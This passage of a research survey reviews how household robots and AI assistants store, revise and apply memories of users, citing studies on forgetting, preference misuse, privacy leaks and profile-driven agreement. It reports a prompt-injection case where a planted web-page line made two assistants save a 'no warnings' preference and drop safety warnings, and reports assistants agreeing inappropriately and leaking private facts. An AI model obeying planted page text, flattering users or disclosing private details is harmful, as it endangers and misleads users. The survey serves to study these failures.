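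EgoAsk stores who owns an object and whether others may use it, so that "Dad's cup" refers to one particular cup. These facts describe relationships between people as much as they describe any one person. If Ruth's brother says he may borrow her good scissors, the robot has learned only what he believes, and perhaps it should ask Ruth.

Separate profiles don't settle what to do when two people want different things. CarryOn's planner applies the profile of whoever makes the request. Suppose Ruth's brother comes to stay and asks for freshly ground coffee at six. The robot starts the grinder and wakes Ruth, because the rule about quiet before seven is in her profile and not in his. The same gap is more dangerous if he asks for a hazelnut cake and the robot bakes it in the tin she uses.

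An agent packing a bag can reasonably consult only the person who asks, because nobody else has to carry the bag. When it cooks, cleans or does anything noisy, it would also have to check the profiles of everyone the action affects, even those who are asleep. The agent should respect some entries in those profiles, such as allergies, no matter who gives the order. Other entries, such as a taste for quiet, allow a compromise. For example, the robot could offer Ruth's brother instant coffee until seven.

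## Keeping knowledge of a home over weeks

In the trials above, a robot had to remember a preference for only one session or until researchers restarted it. Ruth's agent would have to remember for months, while her routines change and sometimes change back. It could store what it learns in the weights of a neural network (the numbers that training adjusts), in written summaries that a language model revises, or in a raw record of what it saw and heard.

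| Where the knowledge is | Main cost | How the agent loses it |
|---|---|---|
| Network weights | Retraining, and old examples to retrain on | New training overwrites old skills |
| Written summaries | A language model has to reread and revise them, often every night | Revisions drop details and conditions |
| Raw record | Storage that keeps growing, and a search whenever the agent needs something | The agent can't find the right entry, or deletes it to save space |

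Real systems mix these. The robot in *A Glimpse into Long-term Physical Coexistence with Intelligent Robots* (2026) keeps lasting facts, preferences and instructions in edited text files, and each day's events in dated notes. The agent uses both to plan, but a software gateway prevents stored text from controlling the robot's movements directly.

### Training can erase old skills

*Continual Learning through Human-Robot Interaction* (2023) defines catastrophic forgetting as an agent's loss of earlier knowledge while learning something new. Suppose a network has two weights, a and b, which both start at 1. Making breakfast requires a + b = 2, which the starting weights satisfy, and tidying requires a = 3. Training on tidying alone raises a to 3 and leaves b at 1, because nothing in the new data depends on b. The sum is now 4, so breakfast fails. Setting a = 3 and b = −1 would have worked for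 both chores, but the network didn't learn those weights because its new training data included no breakfast examples.

The usual remedy for forgetting is experience replay, which mixes old demonstrations into the new training data. *Can Vision-Language-Action Models Learn from Real-World Data Continually without Forgetting?* (2026) studies this in models that turn camera images and instructions into robot movements. Without replay, models that learned one real-world task after another forgot severely, and more than expected from earlier simulations. The study's replay store has a fixed size and is split equally among tasks, so a store of 200 demonstrations would hold 20 per chore for ten chores but only 4 per chore for fifty.

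Which old moments the robot replays also matters. In a demonstration video for *PHASER* (2026), a model learned ten simulated tasks in sequence and, after each new one, performed every task learned so far, for 55 runs in total. It succeeded in 20 runs with ordinary replay and in all 55 with a method that avoids neglecting brief but critical moments, such as first contact with an object.

Forgetting isn't always severe. *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2026) argues that large pretrained models forget little. In *Interactive Continual Learning Architecture for Long-Term Personalization of Home Service Robots* (2024), a robot spent 16 stages learning household objects and where they belong. The network that predicted the locations forgot nothing, and its only errors occurred because the robot had mistaken a fork for a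 spoon.

Even a network that retains everything it has learned can fail in a home, because the robot's actions change the data it is later trained on. *Robots That Take Initiative* (Patel and Chernova, 2026) tested two networks that learn a household's routine over weeks and fetch or put away objects before the person does. On recorded routines, the networks scored 0.63 and 0.68 on F1, an accuracy measure that runs from 0 to 1. They then acted in three simulated households, where a language model generated the person's response to each action. With retraining every five days, their scores fell to 0.22 and 0.002.

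The network that did worse, STREAK, has a mechanism against forgetting. Undoing its wrong moves added about 160 actions for every 100 the person would have performed without a robot. Those moves then became part of its training data. Leaving out the moves the person had rejected made the results worse, probably because the network then trained on a tidier home than the one it worked in. The researchers' own system groups actions into goals, such as making breakfast, and avoids repeating a move the person has just undone. It reduced the person's actions by about 18%.

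Storing personal knowledge in weights has two further drawbacks. Replay needs old demonstrations, so the agent has to keep part of the raw record anyway. Ruth also can't read the weights to find and delete a false belief about her.

### A resident who falls ill twice

A robot can store what it learns about a home as summaries or raw records, and neither requires retraining. *How Should a Home Robot Update Its Memories When Human Routines Change?* (Wang and Srivastava, 2026) compares the two in simulated homes where a routine changes and later reverts.

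Each home has two or three residents, eight or nine rooms, and 76 to 104 objects that the residents move around. Life is normal through day 13. On days 14 to 23, one resident is ill and stays at home, so a glass that is usually in the kitchen is more likely to be on the bedroom nightstand. Normal life then resumes. In a longer version, the same resident falls ill again on days 32 to 41 and recovers for the last eight days.

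The robot answers questions about where objects are. For each question it can look in up to three rooms, and it records every object and person it sees there. Nobody tells it that anyone is ill. The researchers compared five methods, and all but the first used the language model Qwen3.8-27B.

- **Last-seen** is a simple rule. It lists every room where the robot has seen an object, most recent first, and searches in that order.
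- **The claim store** is a set of notes, each with a condition under which it should hold. The model revises them every night.
- **The ACE-style playbook** is a variant of a published method in which the model reflects each night and adds, rewrites and merges notes.
- **History and notes** combines nightly notes with the record of past sightings of the object in question.
- **History only** uses that record and no notes.

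Ten households with eight questions a day over 31 days gave 2,480 questions for each method.

| Method | What guides the search | First room right | Found within three rooms |
|---|---|---|---|
| History and notes | Past sightings and notes | 85.6% | 96.6% |
| History only | Past sightings | 85.2% | 95.9% |
| Last-seen | List of rooms | 82.1% | 95.0% |
| Claim store | Notes | 77.0% | 86.9% |
| ACE-style playbook | Notes | 76.0% | 85.3% |

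The differences among the top three are too small to be reliable, but last-seen beat both summary-only methods in every household. The notes still helped the claim store, whose first guess was correct about 23 percentage points less often when it could write notes but not read them.

Last-seen leads partly because it updates its list whenever the robot opens a door, while the notes change only at night. A version of last-seen that also waited until night did as well as the claim store. Showing the model the record also helped. In a rerun, the claim store's first guess was right 75.8% of the time, rising to 79.9% when the model saw the same day's sightings of the object and 84.1% when it saw the older ones too.

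The longer version covered three households, with 24 questions a day for 50 days. The next table shows how far first-guess accuracy fell on the first day of each illness, compared with the four days before. It covers the 14 objects that change rooms when the resident is ill. For the last column, the researchers replayed the run and discarded each sighting from the first illness as it arrived.

| Method | Drop at first illness | Drop at second illness | Second illness, first one deleted |
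|---|---|---|---|
| Last-seen | 59 points | 31 points | 61 points |
| History only | 47 | 25 | 33 |
| History and notes | 57 | 29 | 45 |
| Claim store | 51 | 48 | – |
| ACE-style playbook | 66 | 63 | – |

The three methods that kept the history dropped about half as far during the second illness as during the first, while the summary-only methods hardly improved. Deleting the record of the first illness removed all of the last-seen method's gain and part of the gain of the other two.

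Last-seen can't recognize an illness, so its gain must have a simpler cause. At the first illness, its list of rooms for the glass might contain only the kitchen. At the second, the list also has the bedroom, below the kitchen. The robot's first guess is still wrong, but it soon finds the glass, and the bedroom moves to the top of the list for the rest of the day. For the first question about each of these objects, last-seen found the object within three rooms 23% of the time at the first illness and 85% at the second. The version that updated only at night had the same old rooms on its list but couldn't reorder them during the day, and its drop in first-guess accuracy didn't shrink at all, so the robot still needed fresh evidence to switch routines.

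These comparisons use only 4 to 11 questions per household on the first day of the second illness, so the sizes of the drops are very uncertain. The robot often saw a moved object in its new room within hours, which makes it hard to separate remembering from quick relearning.

### Why the notes lost the illness

A week after the resident recovered in the ten-household run, the three methods that wrote notes held 426 notes that placed an object where it had gone during the illness. None of these notes mentioned that anyone was ill. Of the 426, 238 gave a time of day as the condition, 133 said "always", 12 said that a person was at home, which was also true on healthy days, and 43 gave some other condition.

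The model had seen a glass on a nightstand in the afternoon, so it recorded the glass, the nightstand and the time. Such a note was wrong once the resident recovered from the illness. The model updated one note when the glass moved to the bedroom and again when it moved back. It then removed the bedroom from that note, which left nothing useful for the next time the resident was ill.

The researchers then tried telling the model the cause. In eight runs of the history-and-notes method, they told it on the night before the illness that the resident was unwell and staying at home. Each time, it predicted which rooms his belongings would move to. The next day, 47 of 59 questions about those objects led to a room it had named.

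In seven of the eight runs, a later update deleted the cause, and in three of those runs this happened within three nights. In one run, the model saw the resident in his office once and concluded that the evidence didn't support an illness. In the same update, it recorded his glass on the nightstand as a plain fact, although the glass was never there when he was well. The nightly update showed the model only that day's sightings and its own notes, so it couldn't compare them with the weeks before. Some of the later deletions may have come after he had recovered, when "he is unwell" was no longer true. Even then, the model could have kept a note for next time, such as "when he is ill, his glass is by the bed".

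In this simulation, the raw record took up little storage. Each sighting took about 200 bytes, and the robot stored less than 75 KB a day, or about 27 MB a year. The model also read less text when it chose a room from the history alone (about 2,900 tokens, or word fragments) than when it used the claim store's notes (3,500).

The simulated robot never misidentified an object, so a real robot's sightings would be messier. Wang and Srivastava tested only two designs for summaries, one kind of change that affected the same person twice, and one language model, with its step-by-step reasoning switched off. A stronger model might guess that someone is ill, and better instructions might stop it from deleting the guess.

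### Notes that get worse with rewriting

Revising notes can make them worse even when nothing in the world changes. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, tested GPT-5.4 on 19 visual puzzles that it could already solve without memory. The model wrote lessons from the correct solutions and revised them after each puzzle. After ten rounds, it solved only 52.6% of the same puzzles. When it wrote its lessons from all the solutions at once, it still solved every puzzle.

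The notes become distorted while the network's weights stay the same, so this problem differs from catastrophic forgetting. The model may combine experiences that don't belong together, drop the conditions under which a lesson applies, or fit a lesson too closely to a few examples. In Ruth's case, "no coffee after a bad night" might become "no coffee".

To find out which part of the update caused the damage, the researchers tested the model on a larger stream of puzzles and limited how it could change its notes.

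| What the model does after each puzzle | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Rewrites old notes | 43.2% |
| Only adds notes | 50.0% |
| Adds and deletes notes but never rewrites them | 64.0% |
| Only adds notes, without seeing the old ones | 70.0% |
| Keeps the raw attempts and writes no notes | 76.6% |

Deleting notes did no harm here, but rewriting them did. Hiding the old notes helped, apparently because mistakes in them influenced the new ones.

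Newer models that managed their own memory showed a similar pattern. GPT-5.5 solved 78% of the puzzles without memory, reached 80% with it and then fell to 68%. Claude Sonnet 5 rose from 40% without memory to 58% with it, then fell to 48%.

Puzzles are very different from chores in Ruth's flat, but in simulated household tasks, updating in batches also gave results 17 to 38 points worse than summarizing everything at once. If her agent keeps summaries, it would probably do better to rewrite them from the full record occasionally instead of editing the previous version every night.

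### Learning what to forget

A raw record grows for as long as the agent works. Bärmann, Plewnia and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Forget*, describe H²-EMV, a system that learns from its user which memories to delete. It stores a robot's experiences as a tree, with single observations at the bottom and summaries of actions, goals and longer periods above them. Each entry has a default lifetime, such as 15 minutes for an observation or a day for a goal. When an entry expires, a language model gives it a relevance score, and the system calculates

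new expiry time = old expiry time + relevance × default lifetime

An entry is removed if it scores 0, while a goal that scores 3 stays for three more days. The model can also keep an entry forever.

The model bases its scores on written rules, which it learns from the user's feedback. Suppose Ruth asks when the robot last saw her keys, but it has already deleted the answer. She can tell it to remember such things in future. In one test, the system's rules covered valuable items in general, with keys as an example.

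The researchers asked about an event after its details had expired, gave this kind of feedback, and later asked about a similar event. The results below are for simulated histories of five episodes.

| System | Correct, first round | Correct, second round | Entries in the tree | Tokens used to answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H²-EMV | 20% | 34% | 52 | 9,400 |
| Tree built when the question arrives, nothing deleted | 58% | 44% | 95 | 14,600 |
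| Plain list of events, nothing deleted | 54% | 58% | – | 9,800 |

The paper's figure of 45% less memory matches the difference between 52 and 95 entries, and its 70% gain in accuracy is the rise from 20% to 34%. The feedback clearly helped, but the plain list gave far more correct answers with about the same number of tokens. The list needed many more tokens only with longer histories. With 25 episodes, it used 37,000 tokens, compared with 10,200 for H²-EMV, but it was right 72% of the time in the second round, while H²-EMV was right only 20% of the time.

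On recordings from a real humanoid, H²-EMV improved from 12% to 20%. The same kind of tree without deletions fell from 36% to 22%, possibly because the growing record made it harder to find the right event. Deciding what to forget took far more computation than answering questions, but the robot can do that work at night.

This is consistent with Wang and Srivastava and with Zhang and colleagues. All three studies found that a robot or language model usually does at least as well with the full record as with a shortened version. Bärmann and colleagues address a different problem, which is what to do when the full record is too large to be practical. A year of one-line sightings fits easily on any computer, but a year of camera images is much harder to store and search.

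The two approaches could still conflict in a home. After Ruth recovers from an illness, ten days of sightings of a glass on her nightstand look irrelevant, and she has no reason to ask about them. H²-EMV would probably delete them before she fell ill again, much as the researchers deliberately did in the returning-illness experiment. An agent short of storage could delete the images and keep a line of text for each sighting.

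### Using remembered episodes in a plan

A household agent also has to act on what it remembers. *Embodied Agents Meet Personalization* (2025) introduced MEMENTO, which tests this with a simulated robot that moves objects around a home. The robot first gets a full instruction that includes a personal detail, such as which mug is the user's favourite. Later it gets the same task with a vaguer instruction, like "Place my favorite mug on the table". A similar object is nearby, so the robot can't succeed by finding any mug.

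GPT-4o completed 95% of the jobs with full instructions, 85% when it needed one memory and 64% when it had to combine two. Llama 3.1 70B fell from 90% to 67% and then to 8%. These models date from 2024, so the scores themselves are out of date.

The models handled personal objects well but did much worse on routines that involved several objects and places. When a remembered preference conflicted with common sense, they sometimes followed common sense. For example, one user liked toys on a bench at playtime, but the robot put them on a table in the TV room. Retrieving more memories made the results worse, even though the right one was always among them.

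Summaries again had no clear advantage over full records. GPT-4o succeeded 83% of the time with either, while the small Llama 3.1 8B dropped from 63% with full records to 43% with summaries. The researchers think that full records also show a small model how to carry out a job, which is separate from knowing the user. Every model did better when the episodes were kept and a user profile was added that linked each person to her objects and routines.

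MEMENTO tests recall more than carry-over, because the goal and the home are the same both times. A successor, *WorldLines* (Zhang, Su and colleagues, 2026), follows simulated households over several days of conversations, chores and changes to appliances. In one example, Bob's coffee timer is set to 08:30 at weekends. One night he sets it to 04:00 by mistake, and the robot corrects it to his weekday time of 07:00. When the user asked what the wrong setting had been, an existing memory system answered 08:30, confusing the weekend routine with the single mistake.

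The researchers' system, ObsMem, never deletes an event. It keeps a history of each object's state, separates what the robot saw from what someone told it, and marks a belief as uncertain when things may have changed out of the robot's sight. On 310 questions, it scored 0.71 out of 1, compared with 0.58 for the best of four existing systems. On household plans, it scored 0.68 against 0.54, but there were only 21 plans. The team that built ObsMem also designed the test.

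ObsMem also writes summaries of episodes and keeps the original events beside them. Without this step, its score on a subset of questions fell from 0.70 to 0.55. In the returning-illness experiment, adding notes to the history had no measurable benefit, perhaps because a short list of sightings is enough to find a glass. But the coffee timer question requires the agent to connect several events, which a summary may help it find.

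### From objects to preferences

Most of this evidence concerns where things are and what happened. Mistakes about those soon show up, but mistakes about preferences may not, because a record of Ruth's purchases doesn't include her reasons.

The loss of conditions should matter at least as much for preferences. When Ruth is ill, she may want toast instead of porridge, ginger tea instead of coffee, and no vacuuming. A nightly summary could turn this into "Ruth prefers toast". The agent would then stop buying oats, over-applying the preference across both time and chores. A dated record would at least show that those ten days were unusual. Remembering that Ruth stayed at home would also help. *HUMEMBR* (2026) describes a robot memory that tracks objects and also people's routines over several days.

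For preferences that people state in words, though, written rules can work better than the raw record, as Hyk and Saisubramanian found in familiar kitchen situations. Their system wrote its rules from a few answers and didn't revise them every night for weeks, so the rules had little chance to get worse.

Researchers have only begun to test preferences over longer periods. In *M2HRI* (2026), long-term memory made robots better at recalling facts and more aware of users' preferences. Without it, they were still coherent but impersonal. *VitaBench 2.0* (2026) comes closer to Ruth's situation. An agent must infer more than 2,000 preferences of 56 users from scattered interactions, and some of those preferences change over time. This benchmark would suit a repeat of the returning-illness experiment, using tastes that disappear and later come back.

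Prohibitions probably need separate treatment. Ruth might mention her nut allergy once, in March, and never again. In Wang and Srivastava's experiment, the model received only the forty most recent sightings of an object, which is enough to find a glass. But if an agent in October looked only at Ruth's forty most recent meals, it would see no nuts and nothing to explain why. It would be safer to keep such rules in a short list that the agent reads before every chore and that only Ruth can change.

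## Language assistants that remember their users

ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini already keep something like the short list that Ruth's agent would read before every chore. *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that these assistants save facts and preferences from earlier conversations and usually add them to the start of each new one. People ask the same assistant about recipes, letters, shopping and their health. These assistants are the most widely used general-purpose agents, and carry-over has been studied more in them than in household robots.

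### From a remark to an answer

Suppose Ruth asks an assistant to plan a trip to Lisbon and mentions that she is allergic to nuts. Two months later, in a new conversation, she asks it for a cake recipe. The allergy affects the recipe only if four steps work.

| Step | What should happen | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Store | The assistant saves "allergic to nuts" | It saves "wants nut-free restaurants in Lisbon" |
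| Retrieve | It finds the entry when she asks about cake | It finds her notes on baking and misses the notes on travel |
| Place in the prompt | The model reads the entry along with her request | The entry sits among hundreds of others, or far back in a long conversation |
| Weigh | The model leaves almonds out of her cake | It ignores the allergy, or refuses to suggest hazelnut chocolates for a colleague |

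Pulipaka and colleagues note that ChatGPT may save memories after each message, while Claude may do so at the end of a session. Either way, the model has to identify the allergy as something that will still matter after the trip. If it later rewrites its notes, it can also drop the conditions attached to them, as the simulated home robot did.

An assistant can fit a short record of its user in the prompt, but it has to search a longer one. The search needn't be elaborate. *Memory Tax* (2026) reports that plain retrieval of similar passages beat many purpose-built memory systems in a comparison on three benchmarks.

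The prompt also includes instructions for using the entries. *CIMemories* (Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2025) used a template that researchers had extracted from the September 2025 version of OpenAI's assistant. The template's instruction was that memories "should be considered in how a response should be constructed". That wording applies equally to a cake recipe and a job application, so the model must work out which memories matter.

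*How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (2026) divides this last decision into three options, in which a preference dominates the answer, supports it, or is left out of it. Ruth's allergy should dominate the choice of cake, her liking for lemon should support it, and neither should affect an answer about her boiler.

### Stated preferences that go unused

*Do LLMs Recognize Your Preferences?* (Zhao, Hong and colleagues, 2025) tested whether assistants follow a preference after the conversation has moved on. Its benchmark, PrefEval, pairs 1,000 preferences with questions whose obvious answers would violate them. For example, someone who dislikes jazz asks what to do in New Orleans. The researchers put up to about 100,000 tokens of unrelated conversation between the preference and the question.

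Accuracy started at about 80% and fell below 30% after five unrelated exchanges. After ten, it was below 10% for most models. But the models often could use the preference when a sentence before the question reminded them to consider it. These are the results for questions about restaurants while travelling:

| Model | After 10 exchanges | After 10, with a reminder | After 300, with a reminder |
|---|---|---|---|
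| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 7% | 45% | 2% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 7% | 91% | 5% |
| o1-preview | 50% | 98% | 98% |

Reminders and similar prompts also made models invent preferences more often, or decline to answer because they couldn't find the preference. In another experiment, adding unrelated preferences to the conversation made Claude 3 Sonnet more likely to follow the first one. Zhao and colleagues suspect that several preferences together draw more of the model's attention to each of them, which would help an assistant that knows a lot about Ruth.

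All these models date from 2024. In *BenchPreS* (2026), ten newer models could all report every saved preference when asked, so recalling preferences from a list in the prompt is no longer the main difficulty. *Towards Natural Personalization* (2026), a later test over long conversations, accordingly scores separately whether the model is aware of the preference, whether its answer fits it, and how good the answer is.

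Inferring preferences from scattered behaviour is still hard. In *PersonaMem-v3*, Jiang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) built 200 simulated users from more than a million anonymized records of social-media activity. Each user's history is about 400,000 tokens long and covers six services, including a chatbot, a calendar and Instagram. The assistant might have to rank Instagram posts using something the user told the chatbot, or notice that the user has moved to another city before recommending a café.

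An assistant can learn little from a single click, so the researchers accepted a lasting preference only if many events supported it. An explicit action, such as a like or a save, counted as one point, and an implicit one, such as a long look, counted as half a point. A lasting preference required 20 points of explicit evidence or 50 of implicit evidence, while a short-term interest needed only 3. From implicit evidence alone, Ruth would have to linger over 100 cake recipes before the assistant concluded that she likes cake. These thresholds suited one dataset, but they show how much casual behaviour an assistant may need to observe to learn what a user could tell it in one sentence.

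Jiang and colleagues tested models including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, as well as coding agents that could search the histories as files. The systems still solved only a limited part of the benchmark. They had the most trouble ranking posts and judging when to act without being asked.

Some apparent under-use of memory may be deliberate. *Memory Tax* found that GPT-5.6 Luna often chose a generic answer over a nearly identical personalized one, apparently because it avoids relying on stereotypes and on health or other private information. The test counted those choices as mistakes. Such caution is sensible when Ruth asks for a film to watch, but it would be dangerous if it led the assistant to ignore her allergy when she asks for a cake.

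### Preferences applied in the wrong situation

The opposite error is common in current models. *PairPref* (Lu, Wu and Zhang, 2026) presents 1,227 pairs of situations in which the user's preference and the wording of her request stay the same, but the preference should guide the answer in only one of the two. The situations differ in things like who the recommendation is for, how much time there is, or what the user can afford.

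One pair of situations is set at a market where the user pays with a wristband and wants advice on which drink to buy. The only coffee she drinks is single-origin and poured by hand. In the first situation, the wristband has plenty of credit, so the assistant should suggest a hand-poured coffee. In the second, it has only enough for the self-service urn. Claude Opus 5 told her to skip the urn and get coffee later at another shop, which followed her preference but didn't help her choose a drink at the market.

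The models did each pair twice, once by choosing among four prepared replies and once by writing their own.

| Model | Both right, choosing a reply | Both right, writing an answer | Used the preference in both written answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.4% | 9.3% | 88.7% |
| Kimi K3 | 59.5% | 10.6% | 83.6% |
| GLM-5.3 | 58.4% | 5.7% | 90.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 57.9% | 17.9% | 71.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 57.9% | 18.3% | 75.1% |
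| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 55.2% | 13.5% | 81.3% |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 54.1% | 12.7% | 81.2% |
| Grok 4.6 | 23.6% | 3.6% | 92.0% |

Most models could usually pick the right replies from a list, perhaps because the list showed that they could set the preference aside. When they wrote their own answers, they nearly always applied the preference. Unlike the agent with eight chores, these models had the facts they needed and still over-applied it.

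The scores for written answers are somewhat harsh because Lu and colleagues left out answers that offered both options, such as one drink if the user is alone and another if she has company. A real user might find such an answer helpful. For GPT-6 Astra, they left out 159 pairs for this reason or because an output was invalid. Even if all 159 had counted as successes, the model would have got only about 29% of the pairs right.

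Better retrieval wouldn't solve the problem. A filter that checked whether the preference was relevant to the request passed it in both situations 98.6% of the time, which is reasonable because a taste in coffee is relevant to any question about coffee. A stricter prompt that distinguished whether a preference is true from whether it applies helped somewhat. With that prompt, GPT-6 Astra used the preference in both situations 54% of the time, and its success rate rose to 26.8%.

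PersistBench tests whether models wrongly carry preferences and facts from one area of life into another. Its 200 samples of this kind each combine a question with a set of memories, some of them from unrelated areas. Across 18 models, the median failure rate was 53%. But Pulipaka and colleagues used an automated search to find memories and questions that made models fail, so the figure measures performance on hard cases, not how often a user would meet the problem.

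They also included 100 questions where the assistant should use its memory, since it could otherwise score well by ignoring it. GPT-5.2 had the lowest failure rates on the cases where using the memory was harmful, while Claude Opus 4.5 did best on those where it was helpful.

Assistants that use more context about a user can bring up personal details where they aren't relevant, a problem Jiang and colleagues call an "over-personalization tax". Examples include bringing up a user's interest in facial surgery when she wants a hotel, or mentioning her favourite food in an explanation of how language models work. They found that adding a memory system made the problem worse in some models and better in others.

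### When a taste for short answers removes a warning

Some preferences are about how an assistant answers, so they apply to every subject by default. In *Remembered as Brief*, Cahyono (2026) tested what happens when an assistant has saved the preference "Prefers short, simple answers". The test used 100 everyday decisions about matters such as health, money and safety. Each decision had a list of two or three critical points, and two judge models checked whether the assistant's answer included them.

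With the preference in memory, the share of answers that left out at least one critical point rose from 16% to 64% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, from 7% to 23% for DeepSeek V4 Pro, and from 4% to 14% for Claude Haiku 5.5. Most of these answers gave no sign that anything was missing. Ruth might ask for short answers once, while her hands are covered in flour, and later get a recipe that doesn't mention that marzipan contains almonds.

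A short answer can still be safe. When asked where to put a generator, Gemini gave a 23-word answer that included a safety warning.

Assistants also turned passing remarks into general traits about the user. In one test, a user said during an unrelated chat that she got anxious and was hopeless with numbers and forms. Four of the five models recorded this in at least 99% of trials, and the fifth in 78%. Later answers on other subjects left out critical points slightly more often, but much of the increase could have come from having an earlier chat, whatever the user said in it.

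An assistant can also save a preference that came from a web page rather than the user. Cahyono gave the models a page to summarize that contained one line addressed to AI assistants. Gemini and DeepSeek saved a preference for very short answers without warnings, as if the user had stated it, in every trial. Gemini then left out a critical point in 93% of its answers, and DeepSeek in 84%. For someone with an attached garage who wanted to keep a generator out of the rain, Gemini's whole answer was "Under an eave or awning", without the warning about carbon monoxide. Claude Haiku 5.5 never saved the planted preference.

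Telling the models never to leave out important information mostly led them to admit that they had left something out. A two-stage method restored more of the missing content in four of the five models. The model first lists what the person must know, without seeing her style preferences, and then writes the answer in the style she likes. This keeps Ruth's taste for brevity from affecting what the model decides is safe to omit, much as the earlier proposal kept prohibitions outside the sum θ + R.

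A record of where each entry came from would also help Ruth find and delete a planted one.

### What the assistant tells other people

An assistant that writes letters can also disclose a true fact to the wrong person. Under Helen Nissenbaum's 2004 theory of contextual integrity, information should flow only in ways that fit the setting in which it was given. Ruth's assistant should mention her allergy when it writes to a restaurant in Lisbon, but not when it writes to her landlord about the rent. A fixed list of secrets can't capture this, because whether to mention the allergy depends on the letter.

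Mireshghallah and colleagues tested this with ten invented people. Each had about 147 recorded facts and 46 writing tasks, such as applying for a loan or describing symptoms in an emergency room. The researchers used GPT-5 to judge which facts belonged in each message, having it imitate people with three different attitudes to privacy, and scored only the cases where all three judgments agreed. They ran every task five times.

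| Model | Unsuitable facts leaked at least once | Necessary facts included |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14.8% | 44.0% |
| GPT-5 | 25.1% | 56.6% |
| o3 | 38.5% | 55.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44.4% | 59.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 46.4% | 52.8% |
| Qwen3 32B | 69.1% | 57.6% |

The leaks included a nursing licence suspension in a letter to a landlord and a divorce case number in a message to a personnel office. The model often kept to the right subject but gave too much detail. In messages to a financial aid office, GPT-5 included 82% of the financial facts the office needed, but it also leaked 14% of those the office didn't need at least once.

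The first column counts a fact as leaked if it appears in even one message where it doesn't belong, so the percentage grows with use. GPT-5's figure was 0.1% after one task, 9.6% after 40 tasks, and 25.1% when it did each of the 40 five times. Similarly, if each letter where Ruth's allergy doesn't belong has a 1% chance of mentioning it, the chance that at least one of 100 such letters does is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. An agent that handles all her correspondence would write that many fairly soon.

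When the researchers added unsuitable facts about a person to GPT-5's memory and kept the necessary ones the same, it leaked more and its messages were no more complete. Telling it to protect privacy reduced the leaks but also made it leave out necessary facts.

These models are no longer current, and the dataset has flaws. *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (2026) points out that many of the dataset's memories make sense only together, and that the public version is missing a large part of its labels. But the general problem also appears in simulated office work, where Fu, Qin and colleagues found violation rates between 15.8% and 50.9% among leading models (*CI-Work*).

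Training can make a model leak much less or much more. In *It Takes Two* (2026), a small model leaked about 26% of unsuitable facts over 48 of the CIMemories tasks before special training and less than 5% after it. In *Privacy Collapse* (2026), by contrast, a model trained further to be helpful starts to volunteer remembered details, such as an inheritance dispute in a visa application.

Another remedy is to keep separate memories for separate parts of life. If the assistant kept facts about Ruth's health in one store and facts about her tenancy in another, it couldn't mention her allergy in a letter to her landlord. But if it filed the allergy under "Lisbon trip", it couldn't account for it in the cake recipe either. Separating memories by project therefore prevents both leaks and useful carry-over, unless some entries belong to every project. *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via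 Structured Memory* instead examines reorganizing the memories in the prompt without removing any.

### A profile makes the assistant more agreeable

Ruth hates waste. If she asks whether she can still eat rice left out overnight, that preference is irrelevant to the answer, but an assistant that remembers it may be more likely to say yes.

Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, measured this tendency in 14 models, counting agreement only when a model accepted a claim that it should have corrected or qualified. They wrote 3,298 messages for simulated people and gave each model the same message with different material before it.

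| What the model reads before the message | Change in inappropriate agreement |
|---|---|
| A paragraph about the user | +7.0 points |
| A paragraph about someone else | Little change |
| The user's profile, then a long personal conversation | +3.5 points |
| The user's profile, then a long scientific conversation | +2.4 points |
| A long personal conversation, no profile | +1.7 to +2.6 points |
| A long scientific conversation, no profile | −1.5 points |

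Without any of this material, the models agreed inappropriately with roughly 22% of the messages on average, so the profile raised the rate by about a third. The rate rose in all 14 models, by anywhere from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. The increase was the same for medium and high stakes.

The comparison with someone else's profile suggests that the model responds to the profile's information about the user and not just to the presence of a profile. Yet a long personal conversation raised agreement even when it came from a different person, so matching the user's views doesn't fully explain the effect, and removing a profile wouldn't eliminate it.

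*Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) found that models tended to agree with users more when they had a memory profile of them. Llama 4 Scout was an exception, possibly because it built poor profiles.

PersistBench reports a much higher figure, a median failure rate of 97% on questions where the user's stored beliefs should make no difference. The gap comes mostly from how the researchers chose their questions. Pulipaka and colleagues again searched for cases that provoke the failure, while Bhattacharjee and colleagues compared responses to the same messages with and without a profile. The second method better measures what a profile adds, but its users were also simulated, and each message was designed to invite agreement.

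Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest leaving the profile out when a question calls for factual correction. That would work well for the rice but would be dangerous for the cake, because whether a recipe is safe for Ruth is a factual question whose answer depends on her allergy. An assistant would have to consider facts about her body and ignore her opinions, which requires more judgement than switching memory on and off.

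### Agents that shop and book

Some assistants also use websites for people, where a misapplied preference can cost money. In *The Behavioral Fabric of LLM-Powered GUI Agents*, Gebreegziabher, Yoo and colleagues (2026) tested whether one statement about a user changes an agent's behavior across different tasks. They built copies of six kinds of website, including a shop, a flight search and a property listing, and set the agents 14 tasks on them. The four agents, including ones based on GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4, received either one of twelve statements about the user or none.

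Six of the statements named a broad value, such as frugality or tradition, and the other six named a more specific preference, such as vegan products or cost savings. Every run started in a fresh browser with the statement in the instructions. The experiment therefore tested only how an agent uses information about a person, not whether it can remember that information.

The statements changed the agents' behaviour across the tasks. Agents with the same value took more similar sequences of actions than agents with different values, though the overlap was small in both cases. An agent given a broad value, such as tradition, usually tried to work out what that value meant on the current page, for example by looking for family-owned cafés. An agent given a specific preference tended to go straight to a filter.

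A broad value applies to more tasks, but it makes it easier for the agent to justify a poor choice. For example, one agent counted organic milk as innovative, and others talked about tradition but then picked a café by its star rating.

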